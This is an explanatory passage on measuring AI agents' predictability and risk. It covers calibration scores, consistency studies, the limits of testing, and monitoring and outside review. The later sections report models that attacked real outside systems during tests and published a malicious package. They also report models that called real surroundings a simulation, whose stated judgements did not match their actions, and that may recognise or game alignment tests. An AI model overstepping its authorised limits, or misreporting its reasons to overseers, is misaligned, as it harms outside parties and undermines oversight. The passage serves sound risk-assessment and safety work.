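Here n is the number of results in the band and N is the total. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in 60 updates and gets 54 of them right, then states 70% confidence in another 40 and gets 36 right. The success rate is 90% in both bands, so the gaps between confidence and success rate are 5 and 20 percentage points. Calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 0.89.

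Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The assessor pairs every success with every failure and counts the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence:

discrimination = (pairs in which the success had higher confidence) / (successes × failures)

Ties usually count as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Statisticians call this measure AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In the example there are 90 × 10 = 900 pairs. The success had higher confidence in 216 of them and the two tied in 468, so discrimination is (216 + 468 / 2) / 900 = 0.5. The agent's confidence therefore doesn't help identify which updates are wrong, even though it varies and is roughly right on average.

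The Brier score combines the two qualities. It takes the squared difference between the confidence c in each task, as a fraction, and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = 1 − (1/T) Σ (c − y)²

In this version a higher score is better, but many textbooks leave out the subtraction from 1, which makes a lower score better. The example agent scores 0.89, which is worse than the 0.91 a forecaster would score by ignoring the agent and saying "90%" every time.

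The scores can rate anyone's forecasts, including those of an employee or another program. For the two candidate agents they come out as follows:

| Agent and forecast | Consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, by someone who knows the ten difficult customers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, by someone who says "90%" every time | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| B, by someone who says "90%" every time | 0.64 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

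Studying agent A can raise the forecaster's score from 0.91 to 1, but studying agent B cannot if its failures really are random. Calibration is perfect in all three rows, so a firm that asked only for a well-calibrated agent could not tell these situations apart.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and changes bookings in a database, which is closer to the firm's situation. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

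Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers switched off random word selection in the models that allowed it, but results still varied from run to run. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Outcome consistency remained modest, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but had barely changed on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

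Even the improvement on τ-bench started from a low base. All the agents were overconfident on that benchmark, and most agents' confidence was useless for deciding which results to accept. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to identify their own failures.

Across the tracker's 15 agents, overall outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and discrimination from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent succeeded on 80% of tasks, but its discrimination of 0.54 was among the lowest. Its Brier score was 0.81, worse than the 0.84 it would have scored by predicting an 80% chance of success on every task. The least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7% of tasks but was more consistent than ten of the others, mostly because it kept failing.

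The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, and the study includes no model released after May 2026. The general trend may continue, but an assessor should not apply these scores to a newer agent.

The researchers also ran each set of tasks with only one standard setup of tools and instructions, so the firm might get different results with another. They asked for confidence after the agent had finished, which is early enough if an employee can still reject a proposed change, but too late to prevent a permanent deletion.

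Flaws in a test can also distort measurements of predictability. When the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks, calibration improved, because an agent that is right and confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. On GAIA, they found that agents could get the answers from a file or from websites, and blocked access to both. An agent that copies the answers will look more predictable than it would be in real work, so the firm should check its own answer key and keep the agent from accessing it.

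### Disagreement between runs as a warning

An assessor can also check whether an agent's runs disagree instead of asking the agent how sure it is. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that required looking up several facts, and ran each question ten times per model, for a total of 8,000 runs. When a model followed at most two different sequences of actions in its ten runs, it was right on 82–87% of questions, compared with 41–65% when it followed four or more. Part of this gap arose because difficult questions cause both disagreement and errors.

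Mehta then compared disagreement with stated confidence on 100 questions, using three of the models. Disagreement had a discrimination of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. Combining the two was no better than using disagreement alone.

For three of the four models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88%, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one percentage point. Agreement also cannot reveal an error that the agent repeats, so it is less useful for detecting errors in more consistent agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61% of its errors on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent model.

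The firm could run each update three times on a test copy and send any update whose results differ to an employee. It would have to restore the copy before each run, because the agent's earlier changes would otherwise alter the task.

A measure of predictability should compare the details of each action as well as the choice of tool. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) recorded 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order but only 0.69 for giving those tools the same details. An agent that calls the "update address" tool in every run may look consistent in a log of tool names even if it enters a different address each time.

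### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is random. They divided it into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the average squared error is (1 − p)² + p(1 − p), where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. On each of agent A's ten difficult customers, p is 0, so the error is 1 + 0 and none of it is variance. Agent B's p is 0.9 on every customer, so its error is 0.01 + 0.09, of which 90% is variance.

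For most tasks, the researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The random share of the error rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and as model size increased, the random share of those errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones.

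If the random share of a system's errors grows with task length, a list of known weak spots will cover a smaller share of the errors on an eight-hour task than on a two-minute one. This matters to an assessor because long tasks also leave more time for something to go wrong unnoticed.

The measure is easy to misread. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to the researchers calling a high random share "incoherence", because a model that almost never errs can have a high random share, while a broken program that always gives the same answer has none. One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They later revised their blog post to clarify that the measure does not track total error.

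Another objection concerns the finding that longer reasoning is more random. Harder questions need more thought, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question and still found more randomness in the longer ones. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* replies that a long argument can justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which may be able to justify only one or two. The pattern might then come from the questions rather than the models. The experiment does not rule this out, so the link between length and randomness is better established than its cause.

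Repetition can remove many random errors. If the firm ran agent B three times on each customer and took the majority result, the failure rate would fall from 10% to 2.8%, provided the errors were independent. Agent A would still fail on the same ten customers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change.

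Mehta found that majority voting helped much less with agents. A vote among three runs raised accuracy by no more than two points, because an early wrong step often led different runs to the same wrong answer. Voting also has to happen before an agent acts, for example by comparing three proposed deletions before any takes effect.

### Forecasts by people and by outside models

People who must intervene need to know when an agent is likely to fail, but evidence suggests they predict this poorly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites an experiment by Nicholas Carlini in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. It also cites research in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable.

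GPT-4 dates from 2023, and an employee who sees one agent's work every day may predict its behaviour better than someone answering an online quiz. The firm can test this by asking the employee, before each update, for the percentage chance that the agent will succeed, then calculating the Brier score of these forecasts. If the score is no better than that from always forecasting the agent's average success rate, the firm shouldn't rely on the employee to know which updates to check.

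A program may do better. Researchers call such a program an assessor. They train it on the record of a system's past successes and failures, and it then estimates the probability of success on each new task. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for comparing assessors, describes the aim as choosing the assessor a that minimises the average loss:

(1/n) Σ S(a(x), v)

Here x describes the task, v is 1 if the system's output was valid and 0 if not, and S is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, such as the squared difference in the Brier score. The assessor does not need access to the system's internal workings, so it is suitable for opaque systems.

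*100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes earlier research in which a small model rejected almost half of a much larger model's failures before the larger model started. If the firm got the same result with agent A, it would stop four or five of the ten bad updates each month. It would also need to count the good updates that the assessor rejected, for the same reason it counts an employee's false alarms.

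Assessors have two main weaknesses. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) reports that when researchers used language models to predict success, the predictions did not carry over well to unfamiliar kinds of task. An assessor trained on British addresses may be useless when the firm starts selling in Japan. The paper also notes that even a perfect assessor could not predict the random part of a system's errors. For agent B, the best possible assessor would output "90%" every time.

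### Whether predictability reduces risk

Agents A and B would each make 120 wrong updates a year if nobody reviewed their work. Agent A would make mistakes on the same ten customers every month, while agent B would make at least one mistake on about 72 different customers over the year. The firm might prefer either, depending on whether one customer can put up with twelve mistakes a year. Agent A is safer only if an employee knows which ten customers it gets wrong and reviews their updates each month. Those ten monthly reviews would reduce agent A's yearly total to zero, while ten monthly reviews of agent B's updates would reduce its total only to 108.

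An agent can also be predictably harmful. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. Consistency also makes some failures larger. If the firm ran twenty copies of agent A, all twenty would fail on the same customers, and one copy could not catch another's mistakes.

But varied behaviour is often harmless and sometimes useful. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that asks for an original marketing speech. The company would be disappointed if it could foresee the wording, but it does want to know beforehand that the speech won't be offensive. Blanchard and colleagues argue that in weapons, even a highly unpredictable component might be acceptable if its actual effect is negligible. The database agent's nightly report could be worded differently every night without adding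 any risk, as long as the numbers were right.

An assessor should therefore specifically measure how predictable harmful outcomes are. A single consistency score for the database agent would combine how consistently it words reports with how consistently it chooses which records to delete.

There is little evidence that predictable agents cause fewer accidents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed the weaknesses behind several real failures, including when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. They also discuss an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Testing the chatbot's confidence might have revealed the problem, but the researchers made their argument after the failures and did not test the systems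 involved. The chatbot may also have given every customer the same wrong answer, in which case it would have been perfectly consistent, and a single check against the airline's policy would have found the mistake.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

Some writers argue that mathematics rules out reliable prediction of AI systems. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

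*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the standard proof, which builds on a result by Alan Turing. In 1936, Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. The argument can be adapted to the database:

1. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it would ever delete a paying customer's record.
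2. Take any program X, and write a new program that first runs X in isolation and then, if X finishes, deletes such a record.
3. The new program deletes the record if X finishes, and never does so if X runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether X finishes. Since this would work for every X, it would contradict Turing's result, so the checker cannot exist.

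Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a given standard of alignment with human values and preferences. They recommend designing a system's architecture from the start to guarantee alignment, including a guarantee that the system always stops after a finite number of steps.

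The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but the firm does not need one that general. *Rice's Theorem*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that a procedure may still give correct answers for a large class of programs. The theorem also does not prevent anyone from finding out what a program does in a limited number of steps. For example, one can find out whether a program will finish within five steps by running it for five steps.

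Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine, partly because it might run any program as part of its work. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, answers that engineers could design a machine that does not run arbitrary programs, and that people routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also questions the mathematics, finding that Rice's theorem does not in general prove that it is impossible to decide whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral.

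The firm can be certain of some things without predicting its agent's behaviour. If an enforced limit on deletions covers every route to the records, it holds whatever the model computes, and an engineer has to verify only the permission system, which is conventional software. Blanchard and colleagues similarly note that a system's hardware and software limit its possible actions, however unpredictable its choices among them.

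Some questions about an agent remain hard to answer even when its task is limited. If the agent reads only messages of 200 characters and stops after ten minutes, an alphabet of 100 symbols still allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different messages. The number is finite, but no computer could test them all, so the firm has to rely on samples. If the agent handles 300 randomly chosen updates without a mistake, the firm can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of updates of that kind, provided the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

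## Assessing systems whose reasons cannot be seen

An assessor cannot look inside an opaque agent to confirm that it behaves the same way in real use as in tests. Even the agent's developer may not find out why it acted as it did. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a test. Anthropic examined training data going back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive cause.

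### What opacity takes from each factor

Opacity weakens human intervention because overseers may not recognise a wrong action, such as a bad merge of records that displays properly. They also need to know why an error occurred to choose a remedy. If an agent merges the wrong records because it misreads one field, correcting the field solves the problem. But if it merges them because its training rewarded a low duplicate count, it may find another way to lower the count once someone blocks the first. Until then, the logs could be identical in both cases.

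Opacity also affects the time available to intervene, because people may not know when the trouble began. An employee who finds a bad merge on Friday needs to know whether such merges started on Tuesday or in March, since that determines which backup is clean. Anthropic faced this problem on a larger scale in August 2026, when it discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic's earlier search for such cases covered about 141,000 test records but left out the relevant set. For about seven months, nobody could have responded to the incident, however quick their stop procedure was.

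Hidden reasons make a system harder to predict because its past behaviour may not carry over to new conditions. Suppose an agent has never deleted an account with an unpaid invoice. It may check for unpaid invoices, or it may check only for recent activity, which customers with unpaid invoices usually have. Both rules give the same results until a customer who owes money has been inactive for a year, when the second rule would wrongly delete the account. An assessor could foresee that mistake by reading the rule, but not from past results alone.

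### How much a clean test can prove

An assessor who cannot read the rule has to test from outside, and statistics limit what such tests can establish. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the assessor finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

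p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in a thousand trials, but the tests alone don't support a stronger claim. A single failure among the 3,000 raises that limit to about 1 in 630.

At an error rate of one in a thousand, an agent that deletes 500 records a week would make about 26 wrong deletions a year. To be confident of an average below one a year, the firm would need about 78,000 trials without a wrong deletion, three times the number of deletions in a year. It would also have to restart the count after every update to the model, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

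The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that someone notices every failure, and that the tests resemble real use. Each assumption can fail in a test that looks thorough:

| Flaw in 3,000 clean trials | Failure rate that the trials can rule out |
|---|---|
| None | Above 0.1% |
| The firm tested 100 customers 30 times each, and the agent always treats a given customer the same way | Above 3% (3/100) |
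| The checker notices only 30% of failures | Above 0.33% (3/900) |
| 2% of real work is of a kind that the tests left out | Above about 2.1% (0.1% + 2%) |

In the first flawed test, the repeats add no information because the agent behaves consistently. In the last, the tests leave out 2% of the work, so the assessor has to allow for the agent failing at all of that 2%. Another 30,000 trials of the same kind would barely change this allowance, but 100 trials of the missing kind would lower it considerably.

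### Tests that a model may recognise

A test can also differ from real use because the model may recognise it as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

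A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be convinced that it is, and it may behave the same either way, but an assessor cannot assume so. Suppose a firm runs 3,000 trials without a failure, and the agent's written reasoning mentions a possible test in 96% of them. Only the other 120 trials are evidence of how the agent acts when it does not suspect a test. With no failures in 120 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/120, or 2.5%. Even this bound is too low if the agent sometimes recognises a test without writing it down.

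A model that recognises a test could bias the results in either direction. It may behave better than it would in real use because training has rewarded good behaviour in similar tests. It may also behave worse, if it treats everything around it as simulated and therefore harmless. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

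Records of real use avoid part of this problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, and several weeks of public use without major incidents made METR more confident in that conclusion.

That kind of evidence depends on people finding the incidents. An early version of the same model had already broken into outside systems in January, and nobody knew. This shows how long a serious incident can go uncounted, although it does not contradict the record of public use, because the break-in happened during a test.

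The database firm can reduce the problem by testing the agent on real work. It could give the agent each day's records, let it issue changes as usual, and have the database log those changes without applying them. The agent would have few clues that this was a test. An employee could compare the logged changes with the changes the agent should have made. The method works less well for long tasks, in which later steps depend on the effects of earlier ones.

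### A test connected to the internet by mistake

Sometimes assessors are mistaken about the test environment. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic explained in July 2026 that the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with the partner.

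Seven runs were involved, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions. Anthropic analysed three of the incidents in depth:

| Model | What its reasoning showed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that the target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it | Attacked the company |
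| An internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica | Attacked outside systems, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly called the surroundings a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |

All three models attacked real systems, but the same remedy would not work equally well for each. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers reran parts of its work with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped in the original run but carried on in most reruns, so an assessor who had seen only the original run would have given it too much credit.

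Anthropic's usual pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits. In terms of the earlier table, the tests omitted a small part of the possible work, and the failures happened in that part.

The figures from these and similar tests also show how much a failure rate depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes these counts in a July blog post and dates the earliest of the incidents to April, because the January case was still unknown.

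Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that a separate incident at UK AISI differed because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access for its test. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs (about 8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%.

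These three rates are consistent. Most of the 141,006 runs presumably never put a model in a position where attacking an outsider would help, while the last exercise did so every time. To estimate the risk in a particular job, an assessor therefore needs to know both how often the dangerous situation arises and how often the system fails when it does. If the situation arises once in 10,000 tasks and the system then fails in 80% of cases, the overall failure rate is 1 in 12,500 tasks. In a new job where the situation arises once in 100 tasks, the same system would fail in 1 in 125.

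Even the 80% figure is uncertain as a forecast. In the replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody can tell from this how they would behave in a real system that they mistook for a simulation.

The database firm could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the test copy still has the real email server's settings, a drill could email real customers other people's invoices. Before each series of tests, an engineer should try to reach an outside address from inside the test copy, because the copy may have outside connections even if the agent's instructions describe it as isolated.

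### What a model says and what it does

When people cannot see a system's reasons, they often ask the system about itself or read the reasoning it writes as it works. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation, admitting that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said.

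AISI found a similar gap when it replayed its own incident. In October 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. A firm that relied on those answers would have expected the model to hold back.

In one experiment on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic showed each piece of information the model had received to a fresh copy of the same model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made this judgement in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

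They then reran the record from the point just before the model committed to the harmful plan, with stronger evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test's limits in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet ended attempts by the original route, though in 22% of reruns the model then looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

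The model's answers also changed with how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When it conceded a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

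Another of these experiments has consequences for human intervention. The researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were within its limits:

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One step earlier | 55% |
| Two steps earlier | 45% |
| Three steps earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An agent can thus become much less likely to follow an instruction after a few more steps of work. If the database firm tested an instruction such as "do not merge records without a matching date of birth" by giving it and checking only the next merge, it would overestimate how reliably the agent follows it overnight. The firm should give the instruction at the start of a long task and check the merges near the end.

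These results come from reruns of one record, mostly with one model, and Anthropic used other language models to classify many of the outputs, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the comparisons between conditions. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of this behaviour, and newer models do better. But two organisations found the same gap in separate incidents, so an assessor should not assume that a model's answers predict its actions unless tests of that model have shown it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the reasoning models write out is becoming a weaker guide to their behaviour.

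To test how its agent chooses, the firm can have an engineer set up a clean-up on the test copy that the agent can finish only by deleting a paying customer's record. The engineer can then count the deletions instead of asking the agent whether it would delete the record.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers have to judge opaque systems despite these difficulties. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, and rates that risk as low.

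Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It considers severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Anthropic lists weaknesses in its case as well. Evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, and a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

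*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. But METR based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

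If an opaque system is unable to cause a certain harm, an assessor can rule out that harm without knowing the system's reasons. But this argument from limited capability has to be made again for each more capable model, and it requires a reliable upper limit on what the current model can do. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not establish such a limit. The model completed some tasks that no public model had completed in METR's evaluations. METR (2026) still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement relied partly on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

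A low rating that depends on a system lacking certain abilities should therefore include a date and a list of those abilities. The database firm might accept its agent partly because the agent has never managed to write a working command that changes thousands of records at once. If the next version can do that, the firm needs a new assessment, even if the agent's error rate on ordinary updates has fallen.

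### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research tries to reduce opacity directly by finding out what happens inside a model. Anthropic used two such tools on its incidents. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns a pattern of internal activity into a paragraph of English. The other, called the T-lens, scores how closely the activity resembles the pattern that usually comes before a given word. The researchers combined them with other methods:

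| Method | What it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's written reasoning | The model writes down what influenced it | It may leave things out |
| Asking follow-up questions | The model knows why it acted and answers honestly | The wording of the question changes the answer |
| Interpretability tools | The tools translate internal activity correctly | The autoencoder can invent explanations, and the T-lens gives only single words |
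| Rerunning an edited record | The edited situation is realistic | The model may continue misbehaviour from earlier in the record |

The interpretability results weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on the model's own account. The researchers treated it as meaningful when both interpretability tools supported the same interpretation, but they found it the hardest to interpret. They trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most because they had more experience interpreting them, although these depend more on the model's honesty.

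At present, interpretability can raise or lower assessors' confidence in an explanation, but they cannot use it to certify that a system is safe. It contributed to this investigation only after the harm had occurred. Many firms also cannot use it, because a business that reaches a model over the internet usually sees only the text the model produces, not its internal activity.

### Monitoring in use

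If tests cannot show how a system will behave later, people can watch it while it works. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, distinguish three kinds of oversight: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring has the advantage of observing the system under real conditions. As UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, it can look for plain mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. The assessor therefore doesn't have to know why the system went wrong.

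Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. The cybersecurity filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three main incidents, and the filters for autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. Another set of monitors, which examine a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

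Catching all three incidents is encouraging, but it is weak statistical evidence. If the incidents were independent, a filter that misses 63% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what it was looking for when it ran these checks. To measure how well a monitor works, an assessor needs many planted errors, including kinds that the monitor's designers did not have in mind.

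Searching old records can reveal when trouble began, even if live monitoring missed it. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million records, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. AISI scanned about 40,000 records of its earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

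Such a search depends on complete records and on a reviewer who recognises an incident. The database firm should keep a log that the agent has no permission to alter, and save the original records with every merge. An employee who discovers a new kind of error can then search for earlier cases and find the last clean backup.

### Outside assessors with inside access

Developers see far more evidence about their models than anyone else, but they have an interest in a favourable verdict. Giving outside assessors access to the company is meant to address both problems. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and workspace. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

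METR's experience suggests that access improves assessors' conclusions. According to its June 2026 progress report, a broader project earlier in the year produced a statement about the limits of risk without the caveats that previous projects had needed. METR (2026) also considers periodic reviews of a whole company more promising than an assessment of one model at its public release. A periodic review can cover models that staff already use internally, and it lets assessors revisit outdated verdicts.

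However, giving assessors access to evidence does not let readers see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

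Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views, developers can learn from one another, and outsiders can tell rigorous assessors from lenient ones. This seems right as long as there is no agreed way to test an AI system's intentions. By contrast, a crash-test laboratory's verdict is useful without the raw data because engineers agree on how to test a car.

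Outside access also helped uncover the January incident by accident, when Anthropic found it while putting together records for METR. An investigator who asks for complete records may expose a gap before examining any of them.

### Limits that hold whatever the system intends

The remaining option is to make the harm impossible, or at least difficult, whatever the system's reasons. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made before resuming most of its work: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their surroundings.

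Evaluation awareness matters much less when limits are enforced, because a blocked command fails whether or not the agent recognises a test. But people set up the limits, and they make mistakes. Anthropic, for example, thought a test environment was isolated when it was not. The assessor should therefore have an engineer retest each limit whenever someone changes the agent's permissions or connections.

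People disagree about how far such limits can replace an understanding of the system. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between specialists who treat the 2026 incidents as a computer security problem and those who treat them as an alignment problem. Anthropic considers secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers, because a model should still behave properly when the other layers fail.

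Limits on what the database agent can do prevent only some of its errors. The firm can block it from deleting any account that has an unpaid invoice or an order in the past year. But the firm cannot block every bad merge without also blocking good ones, because a merge is good only if the two records describe the same person. A rule could reject merges with different dates of birth, but the agent could still merge a father and son if the son's date of birth were missing. The firm still has to estimate how often the agent makes errors that the limits allow, and how often an employee would catch them in time.

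## Combining the three factors into an estimate of risk

Once an assessor has estimated how often a system makes errors and how often people catch them in time, the next step is to combine these figures with the cost of the harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose this formula:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails on a given action. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure becomes harm at automation level A, so it corresponds to the intervention failure probability. E[S | H] is severity, the average loss when harm occurs. Multiplying the three gives the average loss per action over a very large number of actions, most of which cause no loss.

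Suppose the database agent makes one wrong traffic change in 1,000, and the firm loses $100,000 on average when its servers drop requests as a result. If nobody intervened, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 1 × $100,000 = $100 per change.

### What the formula assumes
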